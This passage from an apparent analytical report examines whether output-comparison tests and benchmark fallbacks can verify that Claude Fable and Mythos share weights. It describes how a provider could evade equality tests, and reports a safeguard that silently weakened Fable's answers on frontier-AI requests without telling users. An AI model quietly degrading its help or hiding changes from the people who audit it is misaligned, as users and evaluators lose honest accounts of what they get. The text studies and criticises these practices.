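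Zhang and colleagues count a fine-tuned copy as related to its source, so their test is meant to match the two. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version retrained to follow instructions agreed on 39 of 40 questions, compared with 10 of 40 for an unrelated Qwen model. Turning a text predictor into an assistant takes far more retraining than making an existing assistant more permissive about security work. If Anthropic had fine-tuned Mythos to be more permissive, the test would almost certainly still count it as related to Fable.

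*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it. One company's models probably share a lot of training data, so even a strong resemblance between Fable and an Opus model would be weak evidence that one came from the other.

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the order of the training data. A model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to text it saw late in training, and models derived from it keep some of that pattern. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and for all but six, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern by coincidence was at most about one in 100 million. To apply this test to Mythos, an evaluator would need Anthropic's training order, and a positive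 result would not rule out retraining.

### When only the instructions differ

Equality tests have the opposite weakness, in that they can reject equality when the weights are identical and only something around them has changed. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing each of five small open models with itself after adding a system message. The message was a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. In these 15 comparisons, the MMD test rejected equality ten times (67%) and the rank-based test eight times (53%). The MMD test rejected equality for three of the five models when the message was only a single space.

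Wang and colleagues propose comparing a model's choice of tools instead of its text. For example, they offer the model three equivalent calendar programs, ask it to schedule a meeting, and record which one it picks. A full test uses 20 such situations with 50 answers each, and the MMD measures the distance between the two sets of choices. This test rejected equality in only one of the 15 comparisons (7%), but it told apart all 630 pairs of 36 different open models. It also accepted each of nine closed OpenAI models as equal to itself and told apart all 36 pairs of them.

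The table compares how the five tests did when somebody had changed the instructions or retrained the model.

| Test | Access needed | Same weights, changed instructions | One model retrained from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test of Gao and colleagues | Answers from both | Rejected 10 of 15 | Usually rejects, even after light retraining |
| Rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues | Answers from one, token probabilities from the other | Rejected 8 of 15 | Usually rejects |
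| Tool-choice test of Wang and colleagues | Answers from both | Rejected 1 of 15 | Rejected every pair tried, some with a shared base |
| Provenance test of Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both and from control models | Found 22.6% of related pairs across varied deployments | Accepts by design |
| Stemma | Token scores from one, answers from the other | Found 93.5% of related pairs across varied deployments | Accepts by design |

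The evidence for the tool-choice test is thin, although the test seems to combine the advantages of both approaches. It raised one false alarm in 15, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%. The models it told apart despite a shared base had been substantially retrained, whereas a light adapter for security work might never change which calendar program a model picks. Wang and colleagues write that no black-box method can prove which model is running without access to its weights.

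Whether a rejection counts as a false alarm depends on the claim being tested. Wang and colleagues want to know whether a reseller has swapped the model, so for them a rejection caused by a system prompt is an error. For Fable and Mythos, it could be a real finding. If Anthropic put unlisted instructions ahead of every request to one of them, its list of differences would be incomplete and an equality test should reject, although the evaluator couldn't conclude from this that the weights differ.

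Adding an ancestry test only slightly narrows down why the equality test rejected. If the ancestry test finds no relationship, the models are probably unrelated. If it finds one, the developer may have retrained the model or changed the system prompt, and these are the two explanations an evaluator most wants to tell apart.

An easy extra check is to compare the number of input tokens that each service reports for the same prompt. Extra tokens suggest hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of 75 services on the marketplace OpenRouter reported counts that didn't match the official format. Equal counts prove little, because a provider may leave its own instructions out of the count. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) notes that a dishonest provider could also rewrite the number.

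### Showing that two services are close enough

An evaluator who finds no difference may have collected too few answers to detect one. With 100 answers from each service in the Lisbon example, a test would miss the gap between 30% and 25% almost nine times out of ten. A report of "no significant difference" would then be accurate but provide almost no evidence that the services run the same model.

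An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and assumes that the real difference is at least that large unless there is strong evidence against it. The evaluator then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the services equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

If each service has a 30% chance of answering "Lisbon" to a prompt, the evaluator needs about 1,440 answers from each for an 80% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than five percentage points. For a margin of one point, the evaluator needs about 36,000 from each. No number of answers is enough for a margin of zero, so comparing outputs can never show that two services are exactly the same.

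The right margin depends on what someone wants to infer from the result. A margin of five points may be fine for a customer who wants both models to write equally good summaries. It is too wide for applying one model's result to the other on the coding test in the June system card, where attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 0.45% of attempts. Showing that two systems with that failure rate differ by less than 0.45 points takes roughly 3,800 runs on each, and each run is a whole agent task rather than a one-word answer.

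An MMD has no such natural unit, so the evaluator needs reference points. Gao and colleagues found an MMD of about 0.03 between one company's version of Llama-3 8B and Meta's published weights, roughly the same as between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. With similar measurements for Claude models, an evaluator could set a margin as a fraction of the MMD between two models known to differ.

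### What stands in an outsider's way

The main obstacle is access to the restricted model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, only approved customers in Project Glasswing can use Mythos 5.1. The MMD test requires only a set of answers from each service, so an evaluator without access could ask a Glasswing customer to run the prompts on Mythos and share the results. The evaluator would have to trust that customer to use the agreed settings and pass on every answer.

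Log probabilities would make the comparison far more sensitive, because one request would provide what otherwise takes hundreds of samples to estimate. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed what 11 providers offered in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. Anthropic returned none, and still doesn't appear to offer them.

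AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's page in Amazon's cloud documentation, lists a fixed temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. This setting suits an equality test, since Gao and colleagues also sampled at 1.0. It makes the provenance test harder, because that test compares the most likely next token, which an evaluator would have to estimate by sending every prompt to Fable many times.

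Customers also can't switch off the model's reasoning or write the first words of its answer. Every visible answer therefore follows hidden reasoning that varies between attempts. An equality test is still valid because the hidden reasoning is part of what the evaluator is comparing, but both services must run at the same effort level.

The migration guide also mentions a difference unrelated to classifiers. Fable 5.1 checks that the reasoning attached to a conversation came from that conversation, and Mythos 5.1 doesn't. The two services could therefore respond differently when software resends earlier reasoning in a long exchange. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using single questions. As this example shows, a developer may describe some differences in technical documentation rather than in the system card, so the list of differences needs checking.

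### How a provider could evade the tests

Cai and colleagues studied how a dishonest provider could pass such tests. The provider could serve a quantized copy, mix answers from the real model with answers from a substitute, recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, or stop returning information that testers rely on.

A provider can evade the MMD test by mixing a substitute model's answers with the real model's. In an experiment with large Llama models, Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers with ones from an 8-bit copy, and the test's power dropped to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. This happens because the MMD shrinks to s² times its full value when a share s of the answers comes from the substitute, so at 20% only 4% of the original distance remains. Wang and colleagues' tool-choice test still detected a switch from GPT-4o to the smaller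 GPT-4o mini when 40% of answers came from the real model, but not when half did.

Simpler checks did worse. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to tell quantized models from the originals did no better than chance. Asking a model what it is doesn't work either, because a provider can put a false identity in the system prompt. Cai and colleagues consider comparing log probabilities the strongest software method, but the values vary with hardware and software, and a provider can withhold them.

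These scenarios fit resellers better than Anthropic. A reseller saves money by serving a smaller model, but Anthropic would save nothing by secretly serving a retrained Mythos of the same size. An ordinary mistake is more likely, such as a wrong checkpoint on some servers or a late round of training that nobody mentioned in the system card. The company wouldn't be trying to hide a mistake like that, so outside tests have a reasonable chance of catching it.

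Output comparisons offer much less protection against deliberate deception. Fresh, private prompts make deception harder. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's tool choices passed on the situations used in its training but failed on new ones. But private prompts don't help if the provider recognises the tester's account and sends everything from it to the expected model. Anthropic could identify such an account because it knows who its vetted customers are and stores their traffic.

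### What a customer with both services could establish

A vetted customer who can use both Fable and Mythos is in the best position to run an equality test. The customer could write 25 or more harmless prompts that each have many plausible answers, and collect about 100 answers to each prompt from each service. Both sets of requests should go through the same cloud platform, with the same effort level and no system prompt. Alternating between the services also helps, because one model name can refer to different configurations at different times and for different users (Ristea and Mavroudis, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026). If a configuration changes during the test, alternating keeps that change from looking like a difference between the models.

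Before comparing outputs, the customer should drop every prompt that drew a marked refusal from Fable. If the remaining prompts then produce 2,500 new answers with no refusals, the classifiers' average trigger rate on those prompts is very likely below 0.12%. Blocking by the classifiers could then explain a difference of at most about 0.1 percentage points.

Two control comparisons would show whether the test works:

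- Fable against Fable, in two separate batches. If this comparison fails more often than it should, something in the set-up is causing false alarms.
- Fable against Fable with one added sentence of instructions. If the test misses this change, it is too weak to support any conclusion about Mythos.

A third control, a copy of Fable with a known, small amount of extra training, would be even more useful, but only Anthropic could supply it. Without it, nobody outside the company knows how much a model of this size must be retrained before a test would detect the change.

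If the controls give the expected results and the outputs of Fable and Mythos are equivalent within a narrow margin, the customer could rule out a separately trained model, and probably heavy retraining or a long hidden system prompt on one side. A light adapter or lower numerical precision would remain possible. A clear, repeatable difference would give the customer good reason to ask Anthropic whether the weights or an unlisted part of the configuration caused it.

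A version of Mythos trained for security work would differ from Fable mainly in its answers about security, which Fable's classifiers tend to block. The customer can compare the models only on questions that Fable will answer, so the test can detect retraining only if it also changed the model's answers to those questions. Gao and colleagues' experiment with computer code suggests that retraining might do this, but nobody has shown it for a model the size of Mythos.

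A vetted customer's agreement with Anthropic determines whether the customer may run this comparison and publish the result. Thousands of repeated prompts could also resemble distillation, one of the activities that Fable's classifiers screen for. Wang and colleagues advise auditors to respect a service's terms and rate limits. Getting written permission first would be sensible, especially for a Glasswing customer, because Anthropic could withdraw access to a tool that the customer uses to defend its own software. Asking would alert Anthropic to the test, which matters mainly if the aim is to catch deception rather than mistakes.

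## Measuring the public release with and without its classifiers

An equality test works best on prompts that no classifier flags. But most published numbers for Fable come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring rule, and some of those tasks set off the classifiers. Opus may then supply the answer, so Fable's published score is partly a score for Opus. To compare Fable with Mythos on a benchmark, an evaluator must find out which model answered each task and decide how to count the tasks that Fable did not finish alone.

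### Telling which model answered

Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, lists five categories that the API can give when a classifier blocks a request: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. In June, the list did not include general harms. Evaluators should record the category because the model's own refusals have the same stop reason, "refusal", as a classifier's block, according to Anthropic's guide to billing. Sometimes the category is empty, and the cause of the refusal is then unclear.

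A customer who wants a fallback can list up to three models or let Anthropic choose one for each category. The response then names the model that answered, shows where the handover happened, records every attempt, and now also gives the category behind each handover. *Fallbacks*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, still states that the API omits this category when a fallback model answers, so evaluators using Inspect should check the raw responses.

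Several details of the API can lead to a wrong count:

- After a handover, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These answers have no handover mark, so evaluators have to check which model the response names or look at the record of attempts. Anthropic recognises a conversation by a hash of its earlier content, so repeated runs of one task might also go straight to Opus if they begin with identical text.
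- When the API streams an answer piece by piece, the opening event can name Fable even though Opus finishes the answer. Opus continues from Fable's partial text in this case. Without streaming, it starts again from nothing.
- If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the API returns the refusal. A score can therefore depend on how many requests per minute the evaluator's account allows.
- Batch jobs have no automatic fallback, and the API labels a refused item in a batch as "succeeded".

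Automatic switching is on by default in the Claude apps and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a label on the answer names the model, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless instruction can still lead to a fallback.

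Evaluators who test agents through Claude Code need its session logs. In June, Claude Code recorded each switch between models as a separate event and not in the answer, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. *Which Claude model did Claude Code actually serve you?*, by yurukusa, gives commands for listing the model that served each turn. In Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts, a refused turn ends and leaves the session idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

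An evaluator who ignores these signals will usually count refusals as wrong answers without noticing. UK AISI warns that Inspect normally passes a refused task on to scoring, where it gets a zero "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Inspect can be set to raise an error instead. But all the signals come from Anthropic, so they cover only the switches it reports.

### Three ways to score a fallback

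Let d be the share of tasks on which a fallback acts, A the pass rate on tasks that Fable completes alone, and B the pass rate on tasks that the fallback model takes over. An evaluator can then report:

- a blended score, (1 − d)A + dB, which treats the fallback model's answer as the system's own
- a strict score, (1 − d)A, which counts every task with a fallback as failed
- an answered-only score, A, which leaves those tasks out

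The benchmarking company Vals AI has published enough data to calculate all three. For *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the company ran the model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated several scores, counting every fallback as a failure. The answered-only column below is calculated from Vals AI's counts.

| Benchmark | Attempts with a fallback | Blended | Strict | Answered-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
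| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% (211 of 244) |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% (28 of 67) |

On SRE Bench, the same run gives a score of 11%, 23% or 42% depending on the rule. The blended score describes what a customer gets after setting up a fallback, and the strict score what a customer gets without one. Neither is the score of the underlying model, which would be

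M = (1 − d)A + dM_d

where M_d is the underlying model's pass rate on the tasks that the classifiers took away from it. Nobody outside Anthropic and its vetted customers can measure M_d. The answered-only score differs from M by

A − M = d(A − M_d)

so it is too high if the flagged tasks are harder than the others, and too low if they are easier. This is selection bias, and it grows with the share of flagged tasks. The underlying model might have solved none or all of them, which puts its Terminal-Bench score between 79% and 88%. The same limits for SRE Bench are 11% and 85%, which is hardly a measurement.

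The bias can also arise within a single task, because a classifier may react to something the model finds or does along the way. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that on several of its benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. If stronger attempts reach sensitive material more often, leaving out the flagged attempts removes some of the best ones.

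Leaving tasks out is safer when the evaluator drops the same ones for every model in the comparison. This may make the benchmark easier or harder, but the models are all still scored on the same tasks.

### What evaluators found in June

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch, with Anthropic's support. It used the maximum effort level, set Opus 4.8 as the fallback and reported blended scores. Fable 5 ranked first on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9. Fallbacks occurred on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, but on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, which consists of office-type work.

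On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions as the fallback. Fable's own pass rate on the other 91% was therefore between 48%, if Opus got all of its questions right, and 58%, if it got them all wrong. Opus 4.8 alone scored more than seven points below Fable 5 on the full set, so the fallback cannot account for Fable's lead.

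The 8% is a share of tasks, so it does not contradict Anthropic's figure of under 5%, which is a share of ordinary users' sessions. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens for Fable 5.1. The 8% and 4% figures do not show that the newer classifiers act half as often, because a fallback model that takes over near the end of a long task affects the whole task's classification but produces only a few tokens.

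Vals AI writes in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that it added Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. With the fallback, the system scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the strict score as 55.56%, which would have put Fable 5 in 94th place instead of second.

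The article doesn't give the share of questions that fell back, but these two scores set limits on it. Each fallback can add at most one correct answer, so at least 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.6% of the questions fell back. The strict rule counts every fallback as a failure, and 44.4% of the questions failed under it, so no more than 44.4% fell back. Fable's answered-only score is therefore between 89% and 100%, and its 94th place is not a sign of weak science knowledge.

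The strict rule lowered the score on the whole Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That conclusion seems too strong for benchmarks with few fallbacks, where the three scores are nearly the same, though it is fair for cybersecurity and much of biology.

ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI puzzles test abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation would not expose its private puzzles. The results would have helped check the claim about Fable and Mythos. Abstract puzzles would probably have triggered few fallbacks, so nearly all the answers would have come from the main model.

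All of these scores are for Fable 5 as it was in June. The model scored lower when Mercor reran its coding benchmark after the model returned in July.

### The denominators in Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of projects that professionals had already completed in their own work. An AI agent works on a virtual computer with the relevant software, and a script checks its output against the professional's. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks, of which 150 are public.

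*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5, running in Claude Code, refused about 35% of tasks and handed them to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on the diverted tasks, and 22.0% overall. These figures are inconsistent, because with 35% of tasks diverted, the overall rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% implies that only (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6), or about 15%, of tasks were diverted.

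Some of the denominators can be calculated from the percentages, if each agent tried each task once and either passed or failed. On the tasks that Fable completed alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The only number of tasks up to 150 that produces these two percentages and Fable's is 101, with 23 passes for Fable, 24 for GPT-5.5 and 16 for Opus. The assumption of single attempts looks sound, because the scores that Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists for a later version with 122 tasks also match whole numbers of passes. For example, the top score of 45.9% is 56 of 122.

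The diverted tasks are harder to pin down, because both 9 of 51 and 3 of 17 give 17.6%:

- With 51 diverted tasks, the total is 152 and the diverted share is 34%, close to the reported 35%. The overall rate is then 32 of 152, or 21.1%, and not 22.0%.
- With 17 diverted tasks, the total is 118 and the overall rate is 26 of 118, which is exactly the reported 22.0%. But the diverted share is then 14%.

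The larger number is more likely. It agrees with what the evaluators reported about refusals, and 152 is close to the 150 public tasks. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports leaderboard scores of 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 22.0% for Fable 5, which correspond to 36 and 33 passes out of 150. Another entry, at 23.0%, matches no whole number of passes out of 150, so the entries may be based on different numbers of tasks or runs.

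If this reading is right, about one task accounts for the contradiction. The two pass rates are only 5.2 points apart, so one extra pass among 150 tasks changes the implied diverted share by about 13 points. Rounded scores are therefore a poor basis for estimating a trigger rate, and evaluators should publish the counts.

The drop from 22.8% to 17.6% is also weak evidence that the fallback did harm. With 101 and 51 tasks, the difference is about 0.8 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. The diverted tasks may also have been harder. GPT-5.5's results on the same 51 tasks would help show whether they were.

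### Medical questions that Fable refused

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) used the API without a fallback after public access returned in July. They tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 on eight sets of medical questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. On MedQA, which resembles the American medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 222 of 1,273 questions, or 17.4%. It scored 79.7% on all the questions and 96.6% on the 1,051 it answered, both consistent with 1,015 correct answers.

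Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 equals or beats the other models wherever it answers, but their MedQA numbers don't establish this. They compare Fable's 96.6% on the 1,051 questions it answered with the other models' scores on all 1,273. Opus 4.8 missed 64 questions on the full set, for a score of 95.0%. Fable missed 258, counting refusals, and all three other models answered the same 215 of those correctly. So Opus missed at most 43 of the questions Fable refused, and between 21 and 64 of the questions Fable answered. Opus therefore scored between 93.9% and 98.0% on the questions Fable answered, a range that includes Fable's 96.6%.

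The refusals were also concentrated in Step 1 of the exam, which covers basic science. Step 1 supplied 92.3% of the refused questions and 45.1% of the answered ones. A score based only on the questions Fable answered therefore covers a smaller share of basic science questions than the full exam.

Opus 4.8 correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 questions that Fable 5 refused. If Opus gave the same answers again, Fable 5 with Opus as its fallback would have scored between 93.8% and 97.2%. That is far above the 79.7% it scored without a fallback and probably close to the score of Opus by itself.

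On RareBench, where the task is to diagnose rare diseases from a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, while the other models refused none. Every refusal was a block before any output. Only six answers could be scored, and Fable put the right disease first in four of them. Its strict score is therefore 0.4% and its answered-only score 67%, but neither is informative. Rewording the prompt recovered only 9.3% of the refused cases. Fable answered two cases of Marfan syndrome in one part of the benchmark and refused a third, so the classifier doesn't react to the diagnosis alone.

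Okonkwo and colleagues were puzzled that no refusal led to a fallback. The API listed Fable 5 as the model for all 1,945 refusals, although Anthropic's launch material had described a switch to Opus 4.8. This is the documented behaviour, because the API switches models only when a customer requests it. The researchers also couldn't say whether the biology classifier had caused the refusals. Their list of logged items includes the stop reason but not the category, which might have answered the question.

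### Anthropic's paired scores

Independent evaluators could test only Fable, so the best direct comparison with Mythos comes from Anthropic. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the June system card reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, as reproduced by R&D World (2026). Digital Applied (2026), citing the same card, adds that the scores average five trials and that 20.9% of Fable's trials fell back to Opus partway through.

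Running each of the 89 tasks five times gives 445 trials. Fable's score, Opus's score and the fallback share correspond to whole numbers of trials (375, 368 and 93), but Mythos's 88.0% doesn't. Anthropic may have rounded it or run Mythos a different number of times.

If both models have the same weights, the fallbacks must explain the whole gap between them:

Mythos − Fable = d(M_d − B)

Fable scored 3.7 points below Mythos, and d, the share of trials flagged, is 0.209, so Mythos must have scored about 17.7 points higher on the flagged trials than the system did after falling back to Opus. Over the whole benchmark, Mythos led Opus by only 5.3 points. If its lead had been the same on the flagged trials, the fallbacks would have lowered Fable's score by 1.1 points, to 86.9%.

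A lead of 17.7 points is still plausible, because Mythos is much stronger than Opus at security work, which the cyber classifier looks for, and Opus had to take over half-finished jobs. The September figures from Vals AI are also consistent with this lead. The fallback models passed 16 of the 23 attempts they took over, or 70%, and adding 17.7 points gives 87%, about what Fable 5.1 achieved alone. This is a rough check, since it uses only 23 attempts and a different pair of models.

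Now suppose that the weights differ slightly, and that Mythos does better than Fable by δ points on trials where no safeguard acts. The gap becomes

3.7 = 0.791δ + 0.209(M_d − B)

This single equation has two unknowns, so the published scores fit identical and different main models equally well. A lead of 17.7 points on the flagged trials gives δ = 0, as identical weights predict. A lead of 5.3 points gives δ = 3.3, which would mean that the main models differ. The scores would rule out identical weights only if the gap exceeded 20.9 points, the share of trials that fell back.

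Chance and differences in set-up also make the comparison less certain. If the trials were independent, each score would have a standard error of 1.5 to 1.8 points, and the 3.7-point gap between Fable and Mythos would be about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. Vals AI measured 80.5% for Fable 5 on the same benchmark with the same fallback model, which is 3.8 points below Anthropic's figure and about as large as the gap between the two models. The software around a model can have an even larger effect. In *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026), Fable 5 moved from the middle of a coding leaderboard to the top, with 72.6% of tasks working, when the tester replaced Claude Code with Cursor, another coding agent.

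Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If each score has a standard error of about 2 points, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8. The 5.1-point gap is then about 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. To tell whether fallbacks explain the gap, an evaluator would again need the trigger rate. At a trigger rate of 20.9%, Mythos would have to lead by 24 points on the flagged trials for fallbacks to account for the whole gap.

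Many other benchmarks have no separate score for Fable 5. In the table from R&D World, an asterisk means that Fable "effectively matches" Mythos except when a classifier fires. Humanity's Last Exam has such an asterisk, even though Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on 9% of its questions. The description is still reasonable, because Mythos led Opus there by 9.2 points, and falling back to Opus on 9% of questions would lower the score by less than one point. But since the asterisk stands in for a score that wasn't measured separately, an evaluator can't use it as evidence that two sets of weights behave alike.

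The model names on figures also need checking. Two days after launch, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the June card. It made no such correction in the Terminal-Bench section.

### What task-by-task results would add

Total scores don't show how often two systems succeed on the same tasks, which affects how strong the evidence of a difference is. On the 101 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that Fable completed alone, it passed 23 and Opus 4.8 passed 16. If Fable solved the same 16 tasks as Opus and seven more, chance would produce such a one-sided result only 1.6% of the time. The figure rises to 21% if Fable solved 15 tasks that Opus missed and Opus solved 8 that Fable missed, even though the totals would be the same.

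Pairing the tasks would also make Anthropic's comparison more precise. When two systems find the same tasks hard, their scores rise and fall together depending on which tasks the benchmark contains, and taking the difference task by task cancels this out. With standard errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation ρ between the two systems' results, the standard error of the difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

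If the paired scores had a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, the standard error of the 5.1-point gap would fall from 2.8 to 1.3 points, making the gap four standard errors. This works only if each score's 2-point standard error comes from the choice of tasks. Pairing doesn't reduce variation between repeated runs of the same tasks.

Measuring the gap precisely would still not show whether a classifier or a change in the weights caused it, since either can lower Fable's score. To find out, an evaluator has to sort the tasks by whether Fable ever fell back on them. If the weights are identical and there are no unlisted differences, the whole gap should come from tasks with fallbacks, whereas different weights should leave part of it on the other tasks. The evaluator needs to drop every task with a fallback, not just the flagged trials, because dropping only those trials would filter Fable's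 attempts and not Mythos's.

Suppose that 70 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 never triggered a fallback. Running each of them five times gives 350 trials per model. If the trials were independent and pass rates were near 88%, the models would have to differ by about seven points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real threshold is probably somewhat lower, because repeated runs of one task tend to have the same outcome. Even so, this comparison could detect a clearly weaker model but would easily miss a light adapter, which might change the score by a point or less.

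Anthropic could also measure the missing quantity, M_d, by running the classifiers over Mythos's finished transcripts and recording which ones they would have stopped. Comparing Mythos's pass rate on those transcripts with Fable's on the trials that did fall back would give a value for one of the two unknowns in the equation.

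## Looking for safeguards that change answers without telling the user

Sorting tasks by whether Fable fell back during them works only if every safeguard visibly shows when it acts. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards acted without any visible sign.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's original description of this safeguard, from a passage in the first edition of the system card that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic had limited Fable's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as questions about pretraining pipelines, and the limits would "not be visible to the user". Fable would keep answering without handing over to another model, but Anthropic would weaken its answers through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)". PEFT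 trains a small number of weights, often in an adapter. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

In the launch post, published the same day, Anthropic discussed Fable's other new safeguards but not this one. Its promise to tell users about every fallback was accurate, because the hidden safeguard caused none. But Anthropic also wrote that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in any session without a fallback, which was wrong for a customer whose questions set off the hidden safeguard.

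Protests began within hours. On 10 June Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, and a revised card followed on 11 June. Flagged requests would now get the same visible fallback or API refusal as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology.

Press accounts differed on what the hidden version had done. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable had silently defaulted to a less capable model, although the original card had ruled that out. The difference matters for testing because, if Opus had secretly written the answers, an evaluator could have matched them to Opus's own answers to the same prompts. This comparison wouldn't work for a weakened Fable, which matches no other model that an outsider can use.

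### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build models as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that technical enforcement would stop those most willing to break the terms. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that national security was another reason, because foreign adversaries might use Claude to optimise their AI chips.

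Anthropic did not explain why it had kept the safeguard hidden until it reversed that decision. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its statement. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so the developer needs time to make it robust. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called the choice to hide it "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

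This reasoning has some merit, because people who want to get round the safeguard can learn from each notice which wordings to avoid, and the developer then has to make the safeguard broader to compensate. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic warned users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version. But keeping the safeguard secret also keeps outside evaluators from finding it.

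Some critics objected mainly to the concealment. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier, as it had for cybersecurity and biology. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolies.

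Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Making the safeguard visible does not address that objection. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said the change did not fully restore trust.

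Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-lead of Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Anthropic replied that the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Outsiders had no practical way to check this while the safeguard was hidden.

Lambert's suspicion that Anthropic was protecting its market position is also relevant to whether Fable and Mythos differed "only in safeguards". The hidden safeguard was on a published list, if the system card counts as one. It is more debatable whether the safeguard was there to prevent misuse, since a ban on building competing models serves Anthropic's commercial interest as well as its stated safety aim.

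### Whether the weights were still the same

Anthropic introduced its three methods with "such as" and did not say which it used. In the revised card, it says only that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". So a reviewer has to check the claim about identical weights against each method.

Prompt modification doesn't change a model's weights. The software might add an instruction to keep the answer general, and the same weights would then process a different prompt. Fable and Mythos would still share their weights, but we could infer little about their answers from that, as the 38-point effect of the claude.ai system prompt showed.

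Steering leaves the weight file unchanged too, though only because the software keeps the extra numbers somewhere else. Take a layer of the model that computes h = Wx + b, where b is a fixed list of numbers stored with the weights. Adding a steering vector gives

h + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

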